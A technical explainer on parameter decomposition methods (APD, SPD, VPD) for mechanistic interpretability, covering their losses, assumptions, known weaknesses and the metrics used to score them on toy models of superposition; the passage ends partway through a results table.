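# Parameter decomposition beyond toy models: scaling, hyperparameter sensitivity and validation

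## What parameter decomposition claims to find

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. These methods split a trained network into parts by dividing up its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does with any input. The claim is that each part is a mechanism, one step of the procedure that the network learned. In a language model, one mechanism might supply the fact that the sky is blue, and another might close an open bracket.

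*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025 and tested it on small artificial networks. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which takes less compute and needs less careful tuning. By November, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) had adapted SPD to small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026; dated April) introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applied it to an entire small language model with 67 million parameters.

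### Weights, neurons and superposition

A network passes lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Most of its parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix W turns an input list x into a new list Wx, where each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Simple nonlinear functions are applied between the matrices. The most important one here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

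The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, UVᵀ. Given an input x, it takes the dot product of V and x, then outputs U scaled by the result. V is the "read" vector, which sets the input direction the matrix responds to, and U is the "write" vector, which sets the direction of the output. Every weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and parameter decomposition is largely a search for the right sum.

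The parts that designers build into a network are poor units for explaining how it works. These parts are the neurons (single entries of an activation list after a nonlinearity), the attention heads (the units through which a transformer moves information between words) and the layers. A neuron-by-neuron description is far too long, and its pieces explain little because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though Braun and colleagues grant that such a description is perfectly accurate. Heads and layers are no better, because one computation may span several of them.

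The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent five features as arrows in a plane. Five arrows cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the layer's activation is the point at the tip of that feature's arrow. The network reads the features back by measuring how far this point lies along each of the five arrows. If the arrows have length 1, the reading is 1 for the correct feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. The four wrong readings are called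 interference. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU sets all four to zero, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the offset subtracts from the correct reading.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If two features whose arrows are not neighbours are both present at full strength, their arrows add up to a point in the direction of the arrow between them. The network then outputs a feature that is absent and misses both that are present. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, networks trained on dense features stored only the most important ones, as many as there were dimensions, and stored more as the features became rarer.

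Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that perfectly separate features also produce polysemantic neurons when their directions are at an angle to the neuron axes. Neurons are the wrong unit of analysis whether or not the features are in superposition.

### The requirements on a component

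Parameter decomposition rests on the idea that different inputs use different parts of a network's weights. A network that stores information about the sky and about brackets should not need both for every word it predicts. A piece UVᵀ of a weight matrix outputs zero if the input has no component in the direction V, and even when its output is nonzero, a later ReLU may discard it. For any given input, one should therefore be able to ablate (remove, fully or partly) the unused parts and get the same output as before. Parts that many inputs need together are candidates for a mechanism. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues assume this modularity, reasoning that a network that used all its weights on every input would have no separable parts to find.

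The pentagon's weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is one of the arrows. When only feature 3 is present, only column 3 contributes. A good decomposition therefore splits the matrix into five matrices, each holding one column and zeros elsewhere. All five have rank one, they add up to the original, and only one is needed when a single feature is present. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to break up a matrix, yields at most two pieces here because the matrix has rank two, so it cannot find this decomposition.

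A parameter component is a vector in the space of all the weights of the target model (the network under study). SPD and VPD build components from subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Braun and colleagues required components to have three properties and, in an appendix, described a stricter test for whether a component is idle. The VPD paper made that test a fourth requirement, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same four. Each requirement rules out some worthless decomposition that would satisfy the other three.

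The components must sum to the original network's weights, a requirement called parameter faithfulness. Networks with different weights can behave identically, so without this requirement one could train a substitute that gives the same outputs, decompose it, and learn nothing about the original.

Minimality means that as few components as possible should be necessary for any one input. This rules out treating each individual weight or neuron as a component, because although these sum exactly to the original network's parameters, every input needs a great many of them.

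Each component should be as simple as possible, meaning that it spans few matrices and has low rank in each. Without this requirement, treating the whole network as one component would be a valid but trivial decomposition, since that component sums to the network and no input needs more than one.

Mechanistic faithfulness is harder to motivate, and more depends on it. It requires the output to be preserved under every combination of full or partial ablations of the parts marked unimportant, such as removing all of them, removing half, or scaling one to 40 per cent. An example adapted from Braun and colleagues shows what this rules out. Let θ be all the network's weights in one long list, and suppose nine small expert networks, P₁ to P₉, are each trained on one of nine tasks the target model can do, without looking inside the target model. A tenth component is defined as the remainder, P₁₀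 = θ − (P₁ + … + P₉). The ten sum exactly to θ, and one expert is enough for any input, yet the experts have nothing to do with how the target model works. If the remainder is restored alongside P₁ on an input for P₁, the weights become θ − (P₂ + … + P₉). This is the original network with eight irrelevant networks subtracted from it, and there is no reason to expect it to give the right output.

The VPD paper describes a more extreme version, a lookup table with one made-up low-rank component for every training example, plus a remainder. It meets every requirement except mechanistic faithfulness. Nobody can try every combination of ablations, so the methods sample them, and how reliably the mechanistic faithfulness requirement rules out such decompositions depends on how well they sample.

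The requirements also trade off against one another. Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the principle that the best description is the shortest, with a constant that sets how much extra rank counts relative to extra components. When the constant is zero, all the components merge back into the whole network, and as it grows, every component shrinks to rank one. The number of components found therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of constant as well as on the network.

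Most work in the field decomposes activations rather than parameters. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation list from a few of them. A transcoder is a wide, sparse replacement for a layer, trained to imitate the layer's output. Both reveal what information is present, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) observe in *Weights Read and Write Features* that identifying a feature does not directly reveal which weights create or use it. A transcoder can also compute the same outputs as the original layer in a different way. One symptom is feature splitting, in which one general feature breaks into many narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components avoid splitting because they must still sum to the original weights, so extra components bring no benefit. The lookup table shows that the sum alone cannot guarantee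 this, and the VPD paper's argument relies on ablating components in any combination. The two approaches overlap, since Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be written as a special case of parameter decomposition.

### From toy models to language models

Testing whether a method returns the right parts requires a network whose parts are already known. A toy model is a small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can work out its internal solution independently of the method. This solution is the ground truth, and researchers score a decomposition against its parts, the ground-truth mechanisms. In the pentagon network, these are the five single-column matrices.

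"Known" is a little strong even there. Braun and colleagues call the five matrices "reasonable candidates" for the mechanisms because the matrices sum to the weights, few are necessary per input and each is simple. APD optimizes for these properties, so recovering the matrices shows that the optimization reaches the answer its designers had in mind. It is weaker evidence that these properties define mechanisms correctly, though there is some independent support, since the five features were in the training data by design. The difficulty is greater in transformers. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy ones, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

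One argument for trusting parameter decomposition on language models, where nobody can check the parts it finds, is that it found the right parts in toy models whose answers were known. A second argument usually accompanies it, that anything with the required properties must be a mechanism. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, written by the interpretability company behind VPD, lists properties much like the four above and concludes that "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The developers' announcement, reproduced by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The VPD paper is more careful. It calls such components strong candidates for the mechanisms, and a footnote adds that one would first have to accept that mechanisms exist at all in non-toy networks. Elhage and colleagues had been just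 as cautious about their own toy results, finding it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Both arguments assume that mechanisms combine by addition in weight space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This assumption holds approximately in their toy models and is consistent with current theories of how networks compute in superposition, but whether it holds in a given large network is an empirical question. Even if it holds, the inference can fail in several other ways.

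APD may have been judged against the wrong answer on one of its toy models. The network has 50 neurons and appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, so APD was counted as successful when it found a component for each function. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's apparent advantage to an accident in the set-up that mixed the inputs into one another in the training labels. The advantage grows with the amount of mixing and vanishes without it. If that is right, it was not safe to assume that the network has one mechanism per function, and a decomposition that matches this assumption is weaker evidence for APD than it seemed.

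APD's settings may have been fitted to a known answer. APD often needed extensive tuning before it found the correct solution, and researchers can only tune towards a solution they already know. According to the SPD paper, APD recovers the ground truth only within a very narrow range of settings. One of these is the expected number of active components per input, which nobody would usually know for a language model. SPD removes that setting but keeps others. However, Braun and colleagues had less trouble with larger toy models and suspected that interference in very small dimensions was part of the cause, so the problem might ease with size.

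Parameter decomposition may fail in deep networks in ways that it can't in shallow ones. An early hint came when Braun and colleagues spread their 50 neurons over two layers instead of one, and more components ended up performing two functions. Cao and colleagues suspect that problems arise when a method evaluates components partly by the network's final output, because the training signal must then pass back through all the layers in between. This would get worse with each added layer.

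Finally, Cao and colleagues stress that a weight matrix generally has many decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which one the network uses. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a rank-one piece for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, but any other pair of perpendicular directions works too. If both pieces are needed for every input, they belong together as one component of rank two, and it does not matter which pair the method found.

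A decomposition can also merge unrelated circuits without scoring worse. The VPD paper describes a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and the sum of each group also has rank one. Using these eight sums as components therefore does as well as using the 64 true circuits, both on rank and on the number of components active per input. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in some real VPD decompositions, where one subcomponent served two unrelated computations. They added a penalty to discourage this, but say they are not confident it is the best choice.

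## How the three methods work

APD, SPD and VPD all keep the target model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to train a separate set of numbers, the candidate parts, to lower a loss. The loss is a weighted sum of terms, each of which grows when the parts violate one of the four requirements on components. The methods differ in the size of the parts, how they decide which parts an input needs, and which ablations they try during training.

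### APD: whole-network components selected by gradients

APD works with C components, P₁ to P_C. Each is as long as θ, the list of all N weights in the target model. A faithfulness loss pulls their sum towards θ:

faithfulness loss = (1/N) ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so this is the mean squared error over all the weights. The rest of the procedure concerns which components the model uses on a given input.

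For each input x, APD first runs the target model and computes the gradient of every output fₒ with respect to every weight. This gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the output changes as that weight changes. Its dot product with Pᵢ estimates how much fₒ would change if Pᵢ were gone. APD squares these estimates, averages them over the d outputs and takes the square root, which gives the component's attribution:

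Aᵢ(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · Pᵢ)² ]

This takes one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for each output. The language model that VPD later decomposed has 50,277 outputs, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues thought a sampling technique might reduce the backward passes to one.

APD then selects components by batch top-k, which pools the attributions from a batch of B inputs and keeps the k × B largest. In the pentagon experiment, k was 0.211 and the batch held 2,048 inputs, so 432 components were active across the batch. Each of the five features was present with probability 0.05, so about 77 per cent of inputs had no features. With pooling, those inputs can have no active components, and an input with two features can have two. The user still has to choose k, the average number of active components per input, and a wrong value either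 spreads one function over several components or combines two functions in one component.

The selected components are added together to make a new set of weights, κ(x), and APD runs the network a second time with these weights alone. The minimality loss is the distance D between the two outputs:

minimality loss = D( f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)) )

D can be the mean squared error or, for outputs that are probabilities, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Since k limits how many components take part, this loss forces a few components to perform the whole computation. For the 50-neuron networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the second pass to match the target model's activations after the ReLU, in case the components computed the same output in a different way. They did not think one should match activations everywhere, because in a network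 with superposition the inactive components still add noise that a later nonlinearity removes.

The last term penalizes complicated components. A matrix's singular values are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition gives, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. Gradient descent cannot minimize a count directly, so APD uses a smoother substitute:

simplicity loss = Σ |λ|^p, over all singular values λ of all matrices in the active components

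With p = 0.9, a matrix with a single singular value of 2 has a penalty of 1.87, while one with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours lower rank. The penalty is the p-th power of a Schatten norm. The SPD paper calls it a "spectral p-norm", which is easy to confuse with the ordinary spectral norm, the largest singular value. To avoid a singular value decomposition at every step, APD stores each component as a sum of outer products and penalizes their sizes instead.

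Each full-size component takes as much memory as the target model, so C components take C times as much. If the number of mechanisms grows with the number of weights, N, the memory required grows as N² in the worst case. Ten thousand full-size components for the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed would contain 280 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues expected that limiting components to low rank and a few layers would reduce the memory required, and SPD takes roughly this approach.

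The attributions are a more basic weakness, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, whereas removing a component is a large change. Suppose a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, chooses between two options, and one component supplies the favoured option's entire lead of 10 points. Removing that component would lower the favoured option's probability from 0.99995 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at a lead of 10, with a slope of about 0.000045. The gradient estimate of the change is therefore 0.00045, about a thousandth of the true change, and APD would probably rank the component as inactive.

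Such an error can perpetuate itself. Only the selected components enter the second pass, so only they learn to reproduce the output, and a wrongly selected component is trained to do another's job. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for APD's fragility, along with the abrupt switching that top-k causes and a conflict between two of the losses. The simplicity loss shrinks every singular value, including those of correct components, so the components no longer sum to θ and other components have to make up the difference.

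APD also trains on only one ablation per input, which removes every component it did not select. Its loss does not include the stricter condition that inactive components can be removed in any combination.

### SPD: rank-one subcomponents and random masks

SPD splits each weight matrix W separately, into C subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which is how the pentagon's two-row matrix can have five parts. Rank-one parts also take much less memory. A full 768-by-3,072 matrix has 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one part needs only 3,840 numbers, the entries of U and V. Because every part has rank one from the start, SPD needs no simplicity loss and so avoids the shrinkage. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices into separate parts, which someone has to group afterwards. The grouping was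 obvious in the toy models.

SPD applies the same faithfulness loss as APD to the sums of subcomponents, but replaces the attributions and top-k selection with a learned causal importance function. For each subcomponent i, this function predicts a causal importance gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is meant to indicate how far the subcomponent must be kept on input x. SPD predicts these values because measuring them directly would take far too many ablations.

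In the original version, this function is a set of small networks, one for each subcomponent. Each network takes the dot product of Vᵢ with the activations entering the matrix and passes it through a hidden layer, which has 16 neurons in most of the experiments. The result goes through a hard sigmoid, which replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, whereas an ordinary sigmoid only approaches those values. A prediction could get stuck in the hard sigmoid's flat regions, where the gradient is zero, so SPD gives these regions a slope of 0.01 during training.

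The causal importance is a lower limit on how much of the subcomponent stays. SPD draws a random number r, called a source, uniformly from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent and computes a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the subcomponent runs at 60 per cent of its strength. Other draws of r give values of m from 0.2 (r = 0) to 1 (r = 1). A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can run at any strength from zero to full. A causal importance of 0.95 therefore allows, but does not require, cutting the subcomponent by up to five per cent.

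Multiplying each subcomponent by its mask and adding the results gives a new matrix, W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ. When only feature 3 is present in the pentagon network, a correct decomposition would have g = 1 for column 3 of the first matrix and g = 0 for the other four columns. The product W′x is then the same whatever values the four random masks take, because those four columns multiply zeros.

The stochastic reconstruction loss checks this on the final output, averaged over S random draws:

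stochastic reconstruction loss = (1/S) Σₛ D( f(x | W′(rₛ)), f(x | W) )

In practice, one draw per training step was enough. The loss prevents the causal importance function from marking a needed subcomponent as idle. It also detects some cases that APD's single ablation, which removes every supposedly idle part at once, would miss. For example, if two subcomponents add +1 and −1 to the same output, removing both changes nothing. With independent draws r₁ and r₂, however, the output is off by r₁ − r₂, and the squared error averages one sixth. Training can remove this error only by raising both importances or finding different subcomponents.

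Masking every matrix at once makes for a noisy training signal, however. SPD therefore adds a layerwise version, which masks one of the L matrices at a time and leaves the rest intact:

layerwise reconstruction loss = (1/LS) Σₗ Σₛ D( f(x | only matrix l masked), f(x | W) )

It masks one matrix at a time but still measures the error at the network's final output. This is meant to keep the noise from obscuring the training signal for each matrix. It should not much change which decomposition is best, since masking one matrix is a special case of masking all of them. It takes a lot of compute, because each draw of the masks requires a separate pass for every matrix.

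With only these losses, the causal importance function could set every g to 1, ablate nothing and get a perfect score. The fourth loss prevents that by charging for importance:

importance-minimality loss = Σ |gᵢ(x)|^p, over all subcomponents in all matrices

Since r does not depend on g, the mask changes smoothly with g at a rate of 1 − r. The reconstruction losses can therefore push g up wherever an ablation did damage, while the minimality loss pushes it down everywhere. Because a random mask is almost never exactly zero, gradients also reach almost every subcomponent on every input, even idle ones. Training can therefore still correct a subcomponent's importance when it is wrong, whereas APD's minimality loss could not correct a component that had not been selected.

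In SPD, the exponent p can be greater than 1. This would be a mistake in a sparse autoencoder because the penalty would encourage pointless splitting. With p = 2, splitting a feature of strength 1 into two halves would lower the penalty from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In SPD, both halves of a split subcomponent would still be fully necessary, so each would have an importance of 1 and the penalty would rise from 1 to 2.

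The full SPD loss is the faithfulness loss plus the other three losses, weighted by β₁, β₂ and β₃. The user chooses these weights, as well as p, S and the number of subcomponents per matrix. The weight on importance minimality, β₃, replaces k as the setting that controls how many parts are active, and Bushnaq and colleagues think results are much less sensitive to β₃ than to k.

The tiny importance networks were the part least suited to language models. Each one takes a single number from its own layer as input, but a subcomponent's importance can depend on the rest of the network. Christensen and Smith changed the importance function to handle sequences of words and added a new loss. VPD replaced all the tiny networks with one large network.

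### VPD: a remainder and a search for the worst masks

VPD keeps SPD's subcomponents and its mask formula. Its first change concerns the sum. In SPD the subcomponents only approximately add up to the weights, so VPD defines a Delta component for each matrix to hold whatever is left over:

Δ = W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ

Delta has its own mask, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* writes the whole masked matrix in one line:

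W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ

When all the masks are 1, this is exactly W, so the parts sum to the original weights by construction. But Delta can have any rank, so it could perform a large share of the computation, like the tenth component in the example of the nine expert networks. VPD therefore fixes Delta's causal importance at zero. This makes its mask equal to r, so the output has to be preserved on every input when Delta is removed. A further loss, the mean of Delta's squared entries, keeps Delta small. In the language model run, this loss had a weight of 10⁷ and accounted for about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6 at the end of training, so the total is a poor measure of how the rest of the decomposition is going.

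The new causal importance function is a transformer. At each position in a text, it receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, a total of 27,648 numbers, and returns 38,912 causal importances, one for each subcomponent. Unlike the target model, it can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. This is useful because a subcomponent's output at one position may matter only through the model's use of it at a later one. VPD also applies the masks separately at each position, so different parts of the same matrix can be switched off at different positions.

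The dimensions in the VPD paper imply that this function has about 540 million weights, compared with 67 million in the entire language model and about 121 million numbers in the subcomponents. A network this large might be able to perform the language model's computation itself. It cannot write anything into the activations, but it can pass on information by choosing which parts to keep. In the lookup-table decomposition, for instance, it would only have to recognize the training example and switch on the matching entry.

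In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition can use any method of predicting importance, whereas a powerful encoder in a sparse autoencoder might produce features that the network does not represent. This argument depends on the ablations, which constrain the importance function by letting it set only the lower limits of the masks. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that if training used the importances directly as masks, almost perfect reconstruction would be trivial to achieve and would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model.

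VPD chooses the masks in two ways. The first uses SPD's random draw but replaces the layerwise loss. For each position in each text, VPD picks a random number between 1 and 24, masks that many matrices and leaves the others intact. This covers both of SPD's cases, masking one matrix at a time and masking all of them together, as well as every number in between. It takes one pass, whereas SPD would need 25.

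The second way is to search for masks that change the output as much as possible, because random masks seldom come near the worst case. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents affect one output, half adding +1 and half adding −1, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 3, but a mask that keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones changes it by 50.

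VPD looks for such combinations by projected gradient ascent. It computes the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to every source r and moves each source a small step in the direction that makes the error worse. If a step takes a source outside the range from 0 to 1, VPD moves it back to the nearest end, which is the "projected" part. The sources then go into the usual mask formula, so a subcomponent with g = 1 is still out of reach, and the search can damage only what the causal importance function has marked as at least partly dispensable. The adversarial reconstruction loss is the error that remains under these masks:

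adversarial reconstruction loss = max over r of D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) )

While the search raises this number, the main training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to lower it.

An unrestricted search could tailor its masks to each input, and would then reject even a correct decomposition. The 100 small contributions might be a real fault in the decomposition, but they might also be ordinary interference from superposition, which differs from input to input and normally averages out. Masks tailored to each input would make this interference add up every time. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find masks that do damage on many inputs, since anyone who edits a model will apply the same edit to every input.

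During evaluation, the search therefore uses the same sources for all the texts in a batch. It restarts for each batch and takes more steps than in training.

Starting with fresh sources at every training step would be too slow, so VPD uses persistent sources in training, carrying them over from one batch to the next and updating them three times per batch. A batch has 64 texts of 512 positions, and every position in each of the 64 slots has its own unshared source for each subcomponent, about 1.3 billion in all. New text arrives in every slot at every step, so a source has little time to adapt to any particular passage. The persistent search could also get stuck in a poor local optimum while the adversarial loss looks good, so the evaluation uses fresh sources.

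*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* counts, for each training step, one pass through the target model, a forward and a backward pass through the causal importance network, and a forward and a backward pass through the masked model for every reconstruction loss and every update of the sources. VPD uses one random set of masks and three adversarial updates, the last of which also supplies the loss, so it makes four forward and four backward passes through the masked model per step. The random masks are still useful alongside the adversarial ones because they keep training from stalling early on and from improving worst-case performance by making average performance worse.

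### Separating circuits that share a subcomponent

Importance minimality does not favor separating circuits that share a write vector, as the theoretical network with 64 circuits in eight groups illustrated. Suppose circuits A and B use the same write vector U but different read vectors. Their sum, U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ, still has rank one, so one subcomponent can hold both. If A is needed at 100 positions in a batch and B at 100 others, the merged subcomponent is important at 200 positions and adds 200 to the loss. Splitting it gives two subcomponents that add 100 each, so the total is the same. If both circuits are ever needed at the same position, splitting increases the loss.

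VPD therefore adds a frequency-minimality loss, which charges more per use for subcomponents that are used often:

frequency-minimality loss = (1/BT) Σ |g|^p × log₂(1 + n), where n is the sum of |g|^p for that subcomponent over the batch

B is now the number of texts in the batch and T is the number of positions in each. Without the factor 1/BT, the loss is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, for the two separate ones, so splitting now gives the lower loss. In the language model run, this loss had half the weight of importance minimality, and with that ratio the advantage of splitting disappears once the two circuits share about 18 of their 100 positions.

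The logarithm has some theoretical backing. An error in a frequently used subcomponent does damage in more places, so that subcomponent must be specified more precisely. If the damage from a small error δ grows as a power of δ, the number of bits needed to keep the total damage fixed rises with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is used. The VPD paper says that the formula was found largely by trial and error. The formula also makes the penalty depend on batch size. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to the logarithm for any subcomponent in regular use, which increases the pressure toward fewer active subcomponents even if nothing else changes.

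VPD anneals the exponent p in both minimality losses, lowering it steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the whole run. The ideal target is the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance, which corresponds to p close to zero, but that is hard to optimize from the start. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so training can keep many subcomponents slightly active while their roles are still forming. At p = 0.4 the same importance adds 0.40, while an importance of 1 adds 1 throughout. The pressure to shrink an importance fades near zero at p = 2 but grows there at p = 0.4, which drives doubtful importances all the way to zero. The number of active subcomponents is therefore high at first and falls during the run, so an early count is a poor guide to the final one.

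The VPD loss has five terms. In the language model run, their coefficients were 0.5 for each of the two reconstruction losses, 0.0002 for importance minimality, 0.0001 for frequency minimality and 10⁷ for the size of Delta. Training took 400,000 steps, after 400 preliminary steps that only fitted the subcomponents to the model's weights.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

With SPD, readers had to group subcomponents into components themselves. VPD includes an explicit procedure that searches for the grouping with the shortest description length, measured in bits.

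The procedure first rounds each causal importance to 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.01. It counts a group as active wherever at least one of its members is. With k groups, where group i is active at sᵢ positions and contains rᵢ subcomponents, the cost is:

description length = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Each time a group is active, its description takes log₂ k bits to identify it among the k groups, plus α for each rank-one piece it contains. Merging two groups means identifying one group instead of two when both are active, but it also means describing the contents of both when only one is active.

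For example, take two subcomponents that are each active at 100 positions, 50 of them shared, in a dictionary of 10,000 groups. Naming a group takes 13.3 bits. Kept apart, the two cost 200 × (13.3 + α). Merged, they are active at 150 positions and cost 150 × (13.3 + 2α). Merging is cheaper if α is below about 6.6. More generally, if a fraction c of each subcomponent's active positions is shared, merging pays when

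α < [c / (1 − c)] × ½ log₂ k

The user can therefore choose α by deciding how often two subcomponents should occur together before they count as one mechanism. (Anyone implementing the procedure should note that the merge formula in the VPD paper uses the symbol it earlier defined as the number of positions where both groups are active. The rule for α follows only if the symbol means the number where either is active.)

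The search starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Always taking the best merge can leave the search stuck at a poor grouping, so the procedure ranks all possible merges and picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially down the ranking. At the published setting, it picks one of the five best merges about 63 per cent of the time. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where further merges stopped lowering the objective. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the result because they found that most subcomponents made sense individually, so the "parts" in the published analysis of the language model are mostly subcomponents.

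### Later variants and a comparison

Two later methods change this procedure. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* keeps the adversarial masks but decomposes only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The adversarial search may remove Delta on those inputs, but Delta stays fully on for all other text so that it can hold everything the user did not target. Cao and colleagues instead train each matrix's parts to reproduce that matrix's own output. They leave out the loss on the sum of the weights and the ablation losses because they found that these had mixed or negative effects. Their parts therefore lack two of the guarantees that the original methods were designed to provide.

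| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of decomposition | A vector as long as all the weights together | A rank-one piece of one matrix | A rank-one piece of one matrix, plus a Delta remainder for each matrix |
| How importance is decided | Gradient attributions, then batch top-k | A small trained network for each subcomponent | One trained transformer for all subcomponents |
| Ablations checked in training | Removal of all unselected components at once | Random partial ablations, in all matrices together and in one at a time | Random and adversarial partial ablations in random subsets of matrices, including Delta |
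| Settings the user must choose | Number of components; k; exponent p; weights of the losses | Subcomponents per matrix; exponent p; number of draws S; weights of the losses | Subcomponents per matrix; schedule for p; weights of the losses; main and adversarial learning rates; number of adversarial steps; size of the importance network; α if clustering |

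## Scoring recovery where the answer is known

Braun and colleagues scored APD on the toy model of superposition with two numbers, one for direction and one for length, and Bushnaq and colleagues used the same two for SPD. Both groups compared columns because the expected parts are single-column matrices, like those of the pentagon network.

### Direction and length

Let Wⱼ be column j of the target matrix, P_cⱼ column j of component c, and m the number of columns. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is:

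MMCS = (1/m) Σⱼ max over c of [ (P_cⱼ · Wⱼ) / (‖P_cⱼ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖) ]

The expression in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two columns. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score is the value of this cosine for each column of W and its best-matching component, averaged over all the columns.

A cosine ignores length, so the mean L2 ratio compares the lengths of the same matched pairs:

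mean L2 ratio = (1/m) Σⱼ ‖P_c*ⱼ‖ / ‖Wⱼ‖, where c* is the best match for column j

Suppose a column of W is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the matching component has (0.54, 0.72) in that column, which has length 0.9. The dot product is 0.9, so the cosine is 0.9 / (0.9 × 1) = 1. The directions match exactly, and the length ratio is 0.9.

If the components sum to W, the missing tenth, (0.06, 0.08), must be in the same column of other components, so a ratio below 1 suggests that other components hold a little of this mechanism. The toy model multiplies by W and later by Wᵀ, so a component at 0.9 of the right length, run alone, also produces only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the right signal before the offset and the ReLU.

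MMCS measures recall but not precision, because it checks whether each true part has a learned match but not whether each learned part matches a true one. Suppose two more components, an arbitrary matrix Q and its negative, −Q, are added to a perfect decomposition of the pentagon matrix. The sum is unchanged and the five true columns still have their matches, so both scores stay at 1, even though two of the seven components correspond to nothing in the true decomposition.

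The formula is also applied to one column at a time, so the undecomposed network gets a perfect score on both measures. Its single component is the whole matrix W, and each column of that component equals the corresponding column of W. SPD's components cannot get a perfect score this way because they are rank-one matrices, whose columns all lie along one line. APD's components can have any rank, so their scores are informative only alongside evidence that each component has one large column.

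Random matrices also score well in very small models. In a plane, any direction has close neighbours among 20 random ones, and 20 rank-one matrices with random read and write vectors would have an expected MMCS of about 0.98 on the pentagon. In ten dimensions, 50 such matrices would score only about 0.66. An MMCS of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence of recovery in ten dimensions but weak evidence in a plane.

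Adding a reverse comparison can close most of these gaps. It compares each learned part, as a whole matrix, with the true part it matches best, then averages the scores over the learned parts. It should leave out parts of negligible size, since their directions are arbitrary. Checking the individual length ratios also helps, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1.

### Features in superposition

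The toy model of superposition is trained to return its input x by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is an offset. Both teams decomposed the pentagon version, which has 5 features in 2 dimensions, and a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed versions with an identity matrix in the middle. The scores below are for the columns of W and include standard deviations.

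| Model | Method | MMCS | Mean L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
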